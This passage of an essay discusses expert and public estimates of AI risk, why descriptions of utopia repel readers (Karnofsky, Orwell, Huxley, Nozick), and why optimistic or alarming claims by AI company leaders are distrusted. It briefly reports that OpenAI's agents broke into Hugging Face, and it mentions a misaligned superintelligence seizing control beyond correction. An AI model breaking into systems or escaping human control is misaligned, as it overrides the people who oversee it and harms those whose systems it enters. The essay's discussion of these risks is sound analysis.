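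These comparisons measure general feelings about AI, not how likely people think extinction or utopia is. A person in Jakarta who likes a translation app and a person in Ohio who fears losing a job might give extinction the same chance. The American polls therefore don't show that most people worldwide expect AI to destroy humanity, nor do the Asian results show that people there have considered the danger and dismissed it.

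### How much weight the estimates can bear

AI Impacts says its survey results disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The results do disprove it, even after a generous correction for differences between people who answered and people who didn't. AI Impacts also says its figures are rough estimates and there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

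Waiting won't do much to show whose estimate was best. Suppose one person gives extinction this century a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. They have then given survival 99% and 90%, so if humanity survives, the result favours the first person's estimate by a factor of only 1.1. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. Superforecasters have good records on questions that are settled within a few years, but nobody knows whether that skill extends to an event without precedent.

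The estimates are also hard to use in arguments about policy. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI, in which case those estimates wouldn't be a reason to leave it unrestricted. Another reader thought 2% and 17% should lead to much the same policy, because either is far too high a chance of everyone dying. Either risk does justify precautions, but the difference matters when deciding how much medical progress to give up for them, since halving a 17% risk saves far more lives than halving a 2% risk.

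Many AI researchers, whether optimistic or pessimistic, see some chance of the opposite extreme. In 2023, AI Impacts found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. This may be why researchers in the 2024 survey disagreed about the pace of progress, even though 72% wanted more work on AI safety. When AI Impacts asked what pace would make them most hopeful about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

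## Why descriptions of utopia repel readers

A researcher can give an extremely good future a 10% chance without picturing anyone's daily life in it. Writers who have tried to describe that life have mostly failed to win readers over. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky attributes this to the difficulty of describing a much better world, and doesn't conclude that such a world is impossible or undesirable. He published the essay and a sequel in December 2021, while helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and later joined Anthropic, Amodei's company.

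Karnofsky worries that people who can't imagine a wonderful future will care too little about losing it. He looked for social scientists who studied which utopias people would like and found none. Utopian studies turned out to be mostly literary criticism. Attendees at its annual conference talked a lot about dystopias and often said they had come because it was nearby. One associated utopia with totalitarianism. The fear that utopias lead to violence may explain some of the contempt for them, but Karnofsky concentrates on a simpler problem, that the descriptions sound unpleasant.

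### What people rated highly

Karnofsky picked the most appealing utopias he could find in print, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people, recruited online through Positly, to rate them on a 5-point scale. No utopia averaged as high as 4. Single features of a good world scored much higher, as he reports in the sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each averaged at least 4.5.

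The utopia that did best was about freedom. People could do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else, and technology had made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they wanted. A utopia Karnofsky wrote around government did very badly, which surprised him because the people he surveyed were overwhelmingly on the political left.

The winning text also described everyone as happy and fulfilled, with strong friendships, so its success might have had little to do with freedom. But according to one reader of the full results, a version that didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment still came third.

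The low averages don't show that most people disliked these worlds. If 60% of readers give a utopia 5 and the other 40% give it 2, it averages 3.8, although most readers love it. The scores also depend on the quality of the writing, and a better writer than Karnofsky might have done better.

The three popular features of utopia are all absences of something bad, whereas a full description of utopia must also include what people would do with their time. People may agree more about what to get rid of than about what to put in its place, so the popularity of these features doesn't show that people like the parts of utopia but not the whole.

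Adding features to a description of utopia would lose readers even if each feature were popular. Suppose a description has 20 features, each appeals to 95% of readers, and liking one is independent of liking another. Then only 36% of readers would like all of them (0.95^20). The other 64% would dislike at least one feature of a world they are asked to imagine living in for ever.

### Happiness as relief

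Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. George Orwell made the complaint about dullness as early as 1943, in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*.

Orwell thought Charles Dickens was almost the only modern writer who could describe happiness convincingly. In *A Christmas Carol*, the poor Cratchit family enjoy their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat. H. G. Wells wrote novels about worlds without war, dirt, disease or overwork. Everyone wants to abolish those things, but Orwell doubted that anyone wanted to live in one of Wells's utopias. Jonathan Swift's satire of human folly in *Gulliver's Travels* is devastating, but the wise horses he admires lead dreary lives without quarrels or passion. Preachers could terrify people with detailed accounts of Hell, but fell back on words like "bliss" to describe Heaven.

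Orwell suggests that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only as relief from something. Overworked people pictured Heaven as endless rest. Medieval songs celebrated spring because it brought fresh meat and vegetables after months of salt pork. A utopia makes the relief permanent, and after a while people have nothing to be relieved from. He compares utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

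This explains well why a good future makes poor reading, but it is much weaker evidence of how good that future would be. People rarely feel happy about not having smallpox, yet nobody wants it back. The man with toothache is wrong to think that a painless tooth will keep him happy, but he would still be better off having it treated. Orwell still hoped for a better world. He thought socialists should aim for human brotherhood, accept happiness as a possible by-product, and leave the details open.

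Karnofsky adds that conflict helps people form friendships, because they become close by getting through difficulties together and a lot of humour is at somebody's expense. A reader who pictures a world without problems may therefore picture one without real friends. This worry differs from Bostrom's, which is that people would lose their purpose.

But conflict needn't involve hunger or violence. In a later post, *Utopia links*, Karnofsky suggests that people could get a feel for a better world from ordinary television, such as *The Great British Baking Show* or *Ted Lasso*, where most of the drama comes from competition and relationships. A reader, Kenny Easwaran, proposed the film *Her*, whose hero suffers through a breakup and falls in love with an AI operating system, but in which the world's bigger problems seem to be gone. Karnofsky admits that calling any of these utopias is a stretch.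 Still, viewers care whether a cake collapses even though the stakes are low, so a world without serious suffering wouldn't have to be dull.

### Utopias that people enjoy reading about

Karnofsky thinks the most successful utopias today are probably *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The Culture is an enormously rich civilization in which superhuman AI systems make most of the big decisions and people do more or less as they please. Both series mostly follow people from an advanced civilization as they deal with hostile ones, so most of the action happens in places much less pleasant than utopia. In Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), for example, a champion game-player is bored at home, and the story becomes exciting when he travels to a cruel empire that uses a game to choose its ruler.

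These books and programmes show that readers can like a utopia as the place the heroes come from, but they are weaker evidence that readers would enjoy a long novel about ordinary life there. Readers who would find that novel dull might still want to live in the utopia, because people don't usually judge their own lives by whether they would make a good novel.

*My favorite depiction of utopia*, a post for people who hope that advanced AI will bring about a utopia, lists eleven works besides its favourite that come close to describing one, including the Culture novels and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The favourite is the ending of *Worth the Candle*, a serial by Alexander Wales that runs to 254 chapters, according to Karnofsky. It works there, as Orwell would probably have seen, because readers have followed the characters through a very long story by the time they reach utopia and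 are ready for some relief.

### *Walden Two* and *Brave New World*

*Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes a planned community whose members work an average of four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky accepts that each of these arrangements sounds like an improvement for most people, but when he pictures them together, he sees fake smiles and people half-heartedly playing tennis while wondering what it is all for.

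The more Karnofsky learns about the community, the worse it sounds to him. Its members raise children communally and consider it taboo to thank anyone personally. Counsellors help them follow a code of conduct. He imagines that everyone is afraid to challenge whoever enforces the code, even though the community doesn't use physical force.

He is reacting to Wikipedia's summary of the novel, and a summary makes any society look worse because it leaves out the jokes, the friendships and the people who quietly ignore the rules. A two-paragraph account of an ordinary secondary school, with its bells, uniforms and compulsory games, would also sound fairly sinister. But even a more appealing description of the novel's society would have to include the taboo on saying thank you.

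Karnofsky's second cause, homogeneity, explains much of his reaction. Any one way of life appeals to only a small part of the population, so a picture in which everyone lives that way sounds coercive even if the author never mentions coercion. This is probably the strongest of his three causes. It fits his survey, in which the freest utopia did best and the one about government did very badly, though some respondents may simply have distrusted the government.

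The third cause is that people value many things about their lives that they can't easily name, so an invented world always seems to lack something. Karnofsky thinks, plausibly, that today's world could easily have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people 1,000 years ago, although it is probably much better than theirs. A medieval villager might have been appalled to hear that people would live among strangers, seldom pray, and pay strangers to look after their dying parents. She would have been wrong to prefer her own world if it meant watching half her children die, but she might have been right to object to life among strangers. People who find a future alien may be noticing a real loss, even if that future is better overall.

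Aldous Huxley deliberately made the world of *Brave New World* (1932) dull, homogeneous and alien. It has wealth, peace and advanced technology, and its people constantly say how happy they are. The state engineers and raises every child. Strong feelings are so rare that one young man remembers waiting nearly four weeks for a girl as a horrible experience. An outsider called the Savage says he would rather have poetry, danger and freedom. When Mustapha Mond, one of the world's rulers, tells him he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and also to have cancer, typhoid and too little to eat, the Savage says he claims all of these rights.

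Karnofsky suspects that this sort of story is easy to write, because any future will start to sound bad if it is described in enough detail. But Huxley also gave his state a practice that would be monstrous however attractively it was described. It deliberately stunts some embryos so that they will grow up content to do menial work. Mond's argument is a trick too, since it assumes that anyone who wants poetry must accept typhoid, when people in rich countries have largely got rid of typhoid and still write poems.

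Huxley's fears about sex have been partly tested. Karnofsky observes that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do. But people who want to be monogamous generally don't face pressure to stop, and he thinks the changes have done more good than harm. A custom can be harmless or even welcome when it is optional, even if it would be frightening if everyone had to follow it.

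### Concrete and abstract utopias

A writer could avoid these problems by not describing any particular way of life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Frank Sinatra and the reader's own parents. He proposed a framework of voluntary communities that people could join, leave or start as they liked. The state would protect their rights and make sure that agreements were voluntary, but wouldn't tell them how to live. The utopia that won Karnofsky's survey is similar.

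Karnofsky finds abstract utopias hard to picture, so they don't move him much. He thinks writers who describe daily life in a utopia seem to impose it on everybody, while those who describe only the freedom to choose leave readers with nothing to imagine. He gives Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* as an example of the abstract kind.

The survey result is consistent with this, even though an abstract utopia scored best. People can approve of a world in which everyone does as they please without caring enough to make even a small effort to bring it about.

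Freedom to choose a community also leaves difficult questions. A child born into a strict community never agreed to join it. An adult with no money and no friends elsewhere may be free to leave only in theory. Some ideals also concern the whole world, so someone who thinks extreme inequality is wrong won't be satisfied by moving to an equal village while extreme inequality continues elsewhere.

Some writers list ways life could improve, such as an end to loneliness, friendships that last for centuries, and new kinds of happiness, rather than describe a whole society. A list is easier to picture than a framework and doesn't sound like a plan for everyone's life. Karnofsky's survey suggests that people would like many of the items. But a list doesn't show whether its items are compatible. If people live for centuries and keep reinventing themselves, for example, many of their oldest friendships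 may not survive.

### A range of utopias

Karnofsky's remedy, in *Visualizing Utopia*, is to describe several worlds, each less like the present than the last. He assumes whatever wealth and technology each world requires. He doesn't expect any of them to satisfy most readers completely, but he hopes each reader will find a point on the range, perhaps between two of his examples, that satisfies them.

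| World | What changes | Why it may disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Today without cancer | Cancer disappears, and perhaps other clear evils such as hunger and racism | It is hard to get excited about |
| Art and games | Nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people create far more ambitious art, games and science | Jealousy, failure and inequality remain |
| Art and games with calmer people | Meditation and similar practices make nearly everyone less jealous and less upset by failure | It sounds a little dull, homogeneous and alien |
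| Constant pleasure | Everyone is as happy as possible all the time | Almost nothing of present life survives |

The world of art and games is the most inventive. In one artwork, a person lives about 50 years of a fictional 20th-century life, including a long marriage that slowly and painfully falls apart. Soon after the divorce, they wander into a bar and hear a song that perfectly suits the moment, and the simulation ends. People call the whole experience a "song". Other people fight realistic wars in which anyone who dies leaves the game. People still have careers managing, promoting and repairing things. Fans make fun of one another's taste, and many people fail at what they most want to do.

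Karnofsky expects some readers to say they want to do something more meaningful, like saving lives. He replies that most people don't save lives now, and that those who do aren't noticeably happier or more fulfilled. That is a good answer for most readers, but a weaker one for a nurse who would be sorry to lose her work, even if she is no happier than a games designer.

Karnofsky then puts the four worlds behind four doors in a waiting room. Everyone chooses a door and a way to reconsider that choice. They can remember the waiting room and return whenever they like, or forget it and find themselves back there after ten years, able to choose again. People live long enough to try each door at least twice, for 60 to 70 years each time. Anyone can design a new world and add it to the choices. The scheme would work best for what he calls digital people, minds that run on computers. He finds the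 scheme somewhat satisfying, unlike any of the four worlds on its own.

The range shows what people give up as a world becomes more radical. A reader who hates the idea of constant pleasure can say where the worlds start to go wrong instead of rejecting utopia altogether. The range also helps explain why most of Amodei's medical predictions are easier to like than Bostrom's solved world. Curing a disease changes nothing else that people value, so it belongs at the cautious end.

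But some readers may find no world on the range satisfying. Suppose a reader gives each world two scores out of 10, one for how much better it is than the present and one for how much it keeps of what they love, and wants at least 7 on both. If the two scores always add up to 16, the reader will be satisfied with any world that scores from 7 to 9 for improvement. If they always add up to 12, no world will satisfy the reader, because two scores of at least 7 add up to at least 14.

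The waiting room raises problems of its own. A woman who chooses to forget it may be miserable after a year and not know that she can leave. If a husband wants constant pleasure and his wife wants art and games, one of them has to give way or they have to separate. Somebody also has to check the worlds that people add, since a world might depend on unwilling victims. Karnofsky accepts that even a choice of worlds might not suit everyone.

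### Getting there in steps

Karnofsky expects people to improve the world gradually, through many separate decisions, and to turn back when an experiment goes badly. He doesn't want anybody to pick a utopia and build it. Many things about the present would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who had lived through all 300 years might feel fine about them. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to resist a very different world before going through the steps that would lead to it.

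The physicist David Deutsch goes further. In Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World*, he says he opposes utopianism because progress comes only through small, tentative improvements, and that people will never be satisfied, even when they have solved all of today's problems. His view is closer to Karnofsky's than it seems, because a world that kept improving for long enough would eventually count as a utopia, even if it was never perfect.

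Getting used to a change doesn't show that it was a good one, though. If people lost their influence through gradual disempowerment, they might find every step convenient and end up comfortable. Small steps help only if people can still notice a mistake and reverse it.

### Whether these worlds really would be worse

The causes Karnofsky gives are all about how utopias sound. Readers might instead object because they correctly see that these worlds would be worse to live in.

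Readers who are repelled by a future of constant pleasure may well be right. Nozick's book describes an experience machine that would give people any experiences they wanted while their bodies floated in a tank. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 77% of 1,642 philosophers wouldn't enter it or leaned that way, and 13% would. Most of them have presumably thought about the question for longer than someone rating a paragraph online, so their answers are harder to dismiss as a first reaction to something strange.

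Even so, the machine isn't quite the same as Karnofsky's most radical world. Anyone who enters the machine leaves their family behind, whereas in a world of constant pleasure their family would be happy too. Some people may also refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have. One way to check is to ask whether they would leave everyone they know for an unfamiliar life outside if they learned they had been in the machine all along. People who would refuse both to enter and to leave seem to care more about keeping their present life than about staying out of a machine.

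Karnofsky quotes a less flattering explanation from Robin Hanson, who thinks people praise peace, comfort and fraternity to look good, but that their loyalty to such a world is "paper thin". In Hanson's view, they really crave rising above others by winning fights, and a utopia gives them few excuses to fight. This could explain why people rate "there is no violent conflict" highly but show little enthusiasm for complete utopias. It could also explain the success of the utopia about freedom, which leaves plenty of room to compete.

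But a desire for status doesn't explain why Karnofsky was put off by having to be friends with everyone, or why anyone would mind a ban on saying thank you. And if Hanson is right, a good future needs contests, and the world of art and games has plenty of them. Only one person in ten can be in the top tenth of any one contest, but with thousands of contests, far more people could do well at something they cared about. This wouldn't help anyone who wanted to be the best at everything.

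The best evidence would come from people who had lived in a utopia for a year and could say whether they wanted to stay. Since we have no such people, we can ask whether a better description would remove an objection. A good novelist could probably make the tennis players of *Walden Two* seem truly happy, so Karnofsky's picture of fake smiles tells us little about the community. But stunting an embryo so that it grows up to enjoy menial work would be unacceptable however well it was described. Most objections are harder to classify. For example, some people fear that those who never suffer would become shallow, but nobody has met such a person.

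## Why optimistic claims about AI are distrusted

A person can want the future someone describes and still not believe the description. Dario Amodei saw this coming when he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*. Near the start of the essay, Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI:

- Leverage. Market forces will probably bring about AI and many of its benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do. Work on the risks therefore changes more.
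- Propaganda. An AI company that praises AI can seem to be advertising, or distracting people from the dangers. Amodei also thinks that spending too much time promoting your own business is bad for your soul.
- Grandiosity. He dislikes it when company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world by themselves.
- Science fiction. Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes claims seem unreal, and it carries hidden assumptions about what kind of future people want. He says the result often reads like a fantasy for a small subculture.

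He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear isn't enough to motivate people and they also need hope.

Amodei argues that focusing on risks gives more leverage, because markets will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway. That would be a reason to concentrate on risks even if everybody believed the good news, but it doesn't fit all the benefits he describes. Markets won't simplify the rules for clinical trials, and they have a poor record of getting medicines to people who can't pay. His other reasons are partly matters of principle and partly concerns about how audiences will react.

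### What company leaders have said since

Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is the best-known example. Altman, who runs OpenAI, writes that humanity is close to building superintelligence and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He imagines people solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonize space the next. He says the industry is "building a brain for the world". He also says people will still love their families and swim in lakes, which makes the future sound less alien.

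Readers disagreed about the purpose of Sam Altman's "gentle singularity" essay. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, treats it as a serious attempt to inform people and persuade them that the changes will be manageable. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks Altman for sharing his thoughts but accuses him of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. In *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user compared him to an AI programmed to produce platitudes.

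Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of Altman's statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches", and summarizes his essay as claiming that AI is all upside. That summary is unfair, because Altman writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, that a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users, and that alignment has to be solved before superintelligence becomes cheap and widely available. But he discusses these problems only briefly, so a suspicious reader could miss them.

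His timing hasn't helped either. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, went further in the direction Amodei had warned against. On 20 September 2026 he shared a video of humanoid robots, futuristic cities and settlements on other planets, with the comment "This is the future we shall bring into being". According to Canal 26's *Elon Musk compartió un video del futuro que quiere hacer realidad* (2026), the video is *Age of Beyond*, a science fiction work that the Canadian artist Aze Alter made with AI tools, and it doesn't show any of Musk's projects.

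Science fiction attracts some readers and puts off others, and Amodei may have been thinking too much about those it puts off. In RedState's *A Much-Needed Dose of AI Optimism* (2026), Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asks when popular culture last invited people to imagine technology making the future better. Kendal doesn't welcome every new technology, and has spent years writing about AI as a threat to privacy and liberty.

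If everyone cautious avoids talking about AI's potential benefits, the public will hear about the best case mainly from people who are comfortable making grand predictions. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers who set out to make a positive case for AI, observe that hopes for the technology shrank as it came nearer. They think this happened partly because people working on policy stopped mentioning radical benefits for fear of looking weird.

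Amodei hasn't entirely followed his own advice, and his example shows that a warning can be just as grandiose as a promise. His essay on risks, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world, opens with a scene from the science-fiction film *Contact*. Amodei writes in the essay that humanity is entering "a rite of passage" and will soon receive almost unimaginable power.

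### Why a seller's praise tells people so little

A used-car dealer will say a car runs well whether or not it does, so the buyer learns almost nothing from hearing it, even when it's true. The claim is evidence only to the extent that the dealer is more likely to make it when it's true than when it's false.

Suppose a listener initially thinks a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false. The table uses invented numbers to show how likely they should think the claim is after hearing it from different people.

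| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if it is true | Chance of hearing it if it is false | Listener's new estimate that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company praises its own AI | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| An independent expert praises it | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A company gives a warning that can only hurt its business | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| A company gives a warning that may also help its business | 20% | 15% | 57% |

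The company's praise should barely change the listener's mind, but it shouldn't make them think the claim is less likely to be true. People make that mistake when they dismiss a medical forecast because its author will profit from it.

An optimistic claim about AI can be unreliable even when the speaker is sincere. People who expect wonderful things from AI are more likely to start AI companies than people who expect little from it, so founders as a group would give optimistic forecasts whatever the truth was.

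People in the AI industry who make optimistic forecasts often have a financial interest in being believed. Amodei is preparing an enormous share offering. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Robotics Will Make Work Optional* reports that Musk has repeatedly tied his forecast of abundance to Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. A company that makes robots would be worth a great deal if robots were about to do all the work.

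A seller can earn more trust by making a claim that would embarrass them if it turned out wrong. Altman partly did this in 2025 when he wrote that 2026 would likely bring AI systems that could "figure out novel insights". The mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 suggests he was right, though people are still checking it. He also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, but a prediction that something may happen is almost impossible to get wrong.

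### Whether warnings are any more honest

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in Noema magazine in December 2025, that warnings about AI help the people who build it in several ways. On his view, a company can have reasons to say that its product could kill everyone, so people shouldn't believe the warning just because it seems to hurt the company.

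A company that says it is guarding humanity against danger makes itself seem indispensable. It can then ask for huge investments, light regulation and the right to make decisions alone. It can justify moving fast by saying that a less careful rival will otherwise build advanced AI first. Politicians who worry about a future superintelligence may also pay less attention to present harms, such as software that fires warehouse workers for falling behind. O'Sullivan points out that forecasters have long placed human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is close enough to justify investment now and far enough away to put off accountability.

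O'Sullivan's best evidence is how people acted when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that money mattered more than the mission. That's a reasonable reading, though some employees may have thought the board was wrong about Altman or had handled his dismissal badly.

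Musk's statements give some support to O'Sullivan's view that a company can issue a warning without losing anything. Népszava's *Elon Musk* reports an interview in which he promised abundance and didn't withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Yet he said that even if a button could stop AI development, people probably shouldn't press it. Someone who gives such a warning but keeps building AI hasn't given up any business.

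But O'Sullivan's argument doesn't apply to everyone who warns about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want all development of superintelligence to stop, which would ruin the companies that O'Sullivan says benefit from such fears. Many of the researchers who gave AI Impacts high estimates of the risk of extinction don't run companies. Even a company's warning can backfire, because frightened voters may demand the strict regulation that the company hoped to avoid.

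Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Some people read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about that outcome but no less worried about present harms, which they cared about more in any case.

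This counts against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed capacity for worry. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and can pass only so many laws. O'Sullivan's complaint is largely about governments. He says, for example, that the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute concentrates on extreme, hypothetical risks.

People can also learn only so much from motives. If companies praise AI to sell it and warn about it to seem important, neither kind of statement is much evidence about AI. That's a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the companies, such as drug trials or tests by outsiders, though the dangers may still be real.

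### The claim that one failure is enough

Another objection to optimism, separate from doubts about optimists' motives, is that a good future requires many things to go right, while a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, pessimists have a much easier case to make.

This argument best fits a kind of danger that the physicist Michael Nielsen describes. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap procedure that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. An easily made pandemic virus would be one. If thousands of groups could make it, stopping nearly all of them wouldn't be enough.

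Nielsen thinks people will probably discover such recipes under existing institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. But he thinks the danger depends on existing defences as well as the laws of nature. A virus that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. The order of inventions matters too, since a missile is less dangerous if a good missile shield already exists. Only some recipes would be too powerful for any defence.

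The following invented cases show how much depends on whether people can repair mistakes and have more than one way to succeed. Each case assumes that its events are independent.

| Assumption | Chance that things go well |
|---|---|
| A failure has a 10% chance each year for 50 years, and any failure is final | 0.5% |
| The same, but people repair 99% of failures in time | 95% |
| Success requires ten steps, each with an 80% chance | 11% |
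| Success requires any one of ten routes, each with a 20% chance | 89% |

Medicine is mostly like the last case. If one Alzheimer's drug fails, patients can still benefit from another drug, a vaccine or a way of preventing the disease. If AI cured only half the diseases on Amodei's list, the world would still be far better than it is now. A misaligned superintelligence that had already taken control would be like the first case, because nobody would be able to correct it.

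The routes in the last case may not be independent, though. If all ten treatments depend on the same powerful AI and nobody can make that AI safe, they will all fail. Repairs can also stop working if progress becomes too fast for people to notice one mistake before the next.

The asymmetry also gets stronger as the standard for success rises. A future can contain many errors and still be much better than today, but even mildly bad values would keep it from realizing most of what humanity could ever achieve if they lasted forever. However, some catastrophes, like the one in Carlsmith's six premises, also require a long series of events.

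Altman expects some things to go "really wrong" but thinks people can repair mistakes because society is resilient and will learn and adapt quickly. Nielsen quotes a more cautious view from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that safety could come only from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Both views depend on no single mistake being fatal, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this holds for superintelligence.

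Optimists and pessimists both struggle to support their claims about advanced AI with specifics. If Amodei could explain exactly how AI will cure Alzheimer's, scientists could try it now without waiting for a better AI. Similarly, Nielsen points out that any route to extinction a person can describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. For pessimists, a really convincing warning may also lead people to prevent the disaster, and most people sensibly hesitate to publish instructions for causing human extinction.

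### What experiments say about detail and belief

Classic experiments suggest that detail often makes a scenario easier to believe, so the amount of detail in utopias may not be why people find them hard to believe.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

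Experts also committed the conjunction fallacy when judging world events. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of very high answers, was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

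The invasion made the break easier to believe by giving a reason for it. A utopian writer can likewise make a good outcome easier to believe by giving it a cause. "A tax on robots pays everyone an income, and poverty ends" may well be more convincing than "poverty ends", which sounds like a slogan, even though the extra detail makes the story less probable.

Not every added detail would make an optimistic claim more believable. Linda's feminism fitted what the students had just read about her, but someone who distrusts AI companies would probably find "the companies shared their profits and everyone became rich" harder to believe than "everyone became rich".

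Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll reports that before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did. He found a similar effect when people imagined a good or a bad season for a university football team. Asking people to explain the result they had imagined did not strengthen the effect, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

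Imagining an event makes it seem more likely only if the event is easy to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness. When its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and tiredness, students who imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made the illness seem less likely.

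These results suggest that detail should make a modest utopia more believable but could make a radical one less so. Most people can picture a grandmother who still recognizes her family at 95, but few can picture life with a redesigned mind, and struggling to imagine it may convince people that it won't happen. None of these experiments involved a speaker with something to sell, so they don't show how much a vivid description would help a company that people already distrust.

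Negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than equally good ones, puts any description of a utopia at a disadvantage. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised its click-through rate by 2.3%. This effect is small, and people often click on things they don't believe.

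In *Sad, Thus True* (2009), Benjamin Hilbig studied belief more directly. He showed people the same statistics in positive or negative wording, as one might say that 80% of businesses survive their first year or that 20% fail. People were more inclined to accept the negative versions as true. A utopia therefore starts at a disadvantage. Good writing can reduce that disadvantage, but an equally well-written dystopia would still be easier to believe.

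### Promises that came true and promises that didn't

Altman's claim that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp" echoed a famous failed prediction. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", but more than seventy years later Americans still pay for it by the kilowatt-hour.

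People rarely quote Strauss's other predictions from the same speech, which turned out better. He expected the next generation to travel by air quickly and with little danger, to know great regional famines only from history, and to live far longer as scientists came to understand ageing. Flying did become very safe. Famines have become much rarer but still happen. American life expectancy has risen from about 70 to about 79, a smaller gain than "far longer" suggests, and scientists still don't know how to stop ageing.

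AI has its own history of disappointment, including the slipping forecasts O'Sullivan describes. Amodei admits that mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did useful work but didn't transform the field as people had hoped.

Musk's promises are easier to check because they are about things people can go and see. His tunnelling firm, The Boring Company, has announced tunnels that it never built, according to Canal 26, though it does run a system in Las Vegas. In response to the video of September 2026, he said the company was working on a link between Austin and San Antonio that could exceed 200 miles an hour and take less than half an hour. The cities are about 80 miles apart, so the trip would take about 24 minutes at 200 miles an hour, which is consistent with his claim. But the company has published no cost or schedule, and its record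 is a good reason to wait for both before trusting the promise.

Past failed promises don't show that the next one will fail, and sceptics have been wrong too. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, called the atomic bomb project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and said the bomb would never go off. Nielsen stresses that Leahy was no fool, since he had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. His experience with chemical explosives misled him about a new kind of physics. People also remember the funniest mistakes on both sides, so anecdotes can't show how often confident predictions come true.

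Even if a technology works, it may not benefit ordinary people as its promoters promised. At the White House in September 2026, Musk predicted an "age of abundance" and a "universal high income", according to *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026). In response, the TechRadar column *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream* dismisses the idea as snake oil. Some of the people who replied to an earlier clip of Musk, described by IBTimes Australia, had a different objection, and one asked who would own and control the AI.

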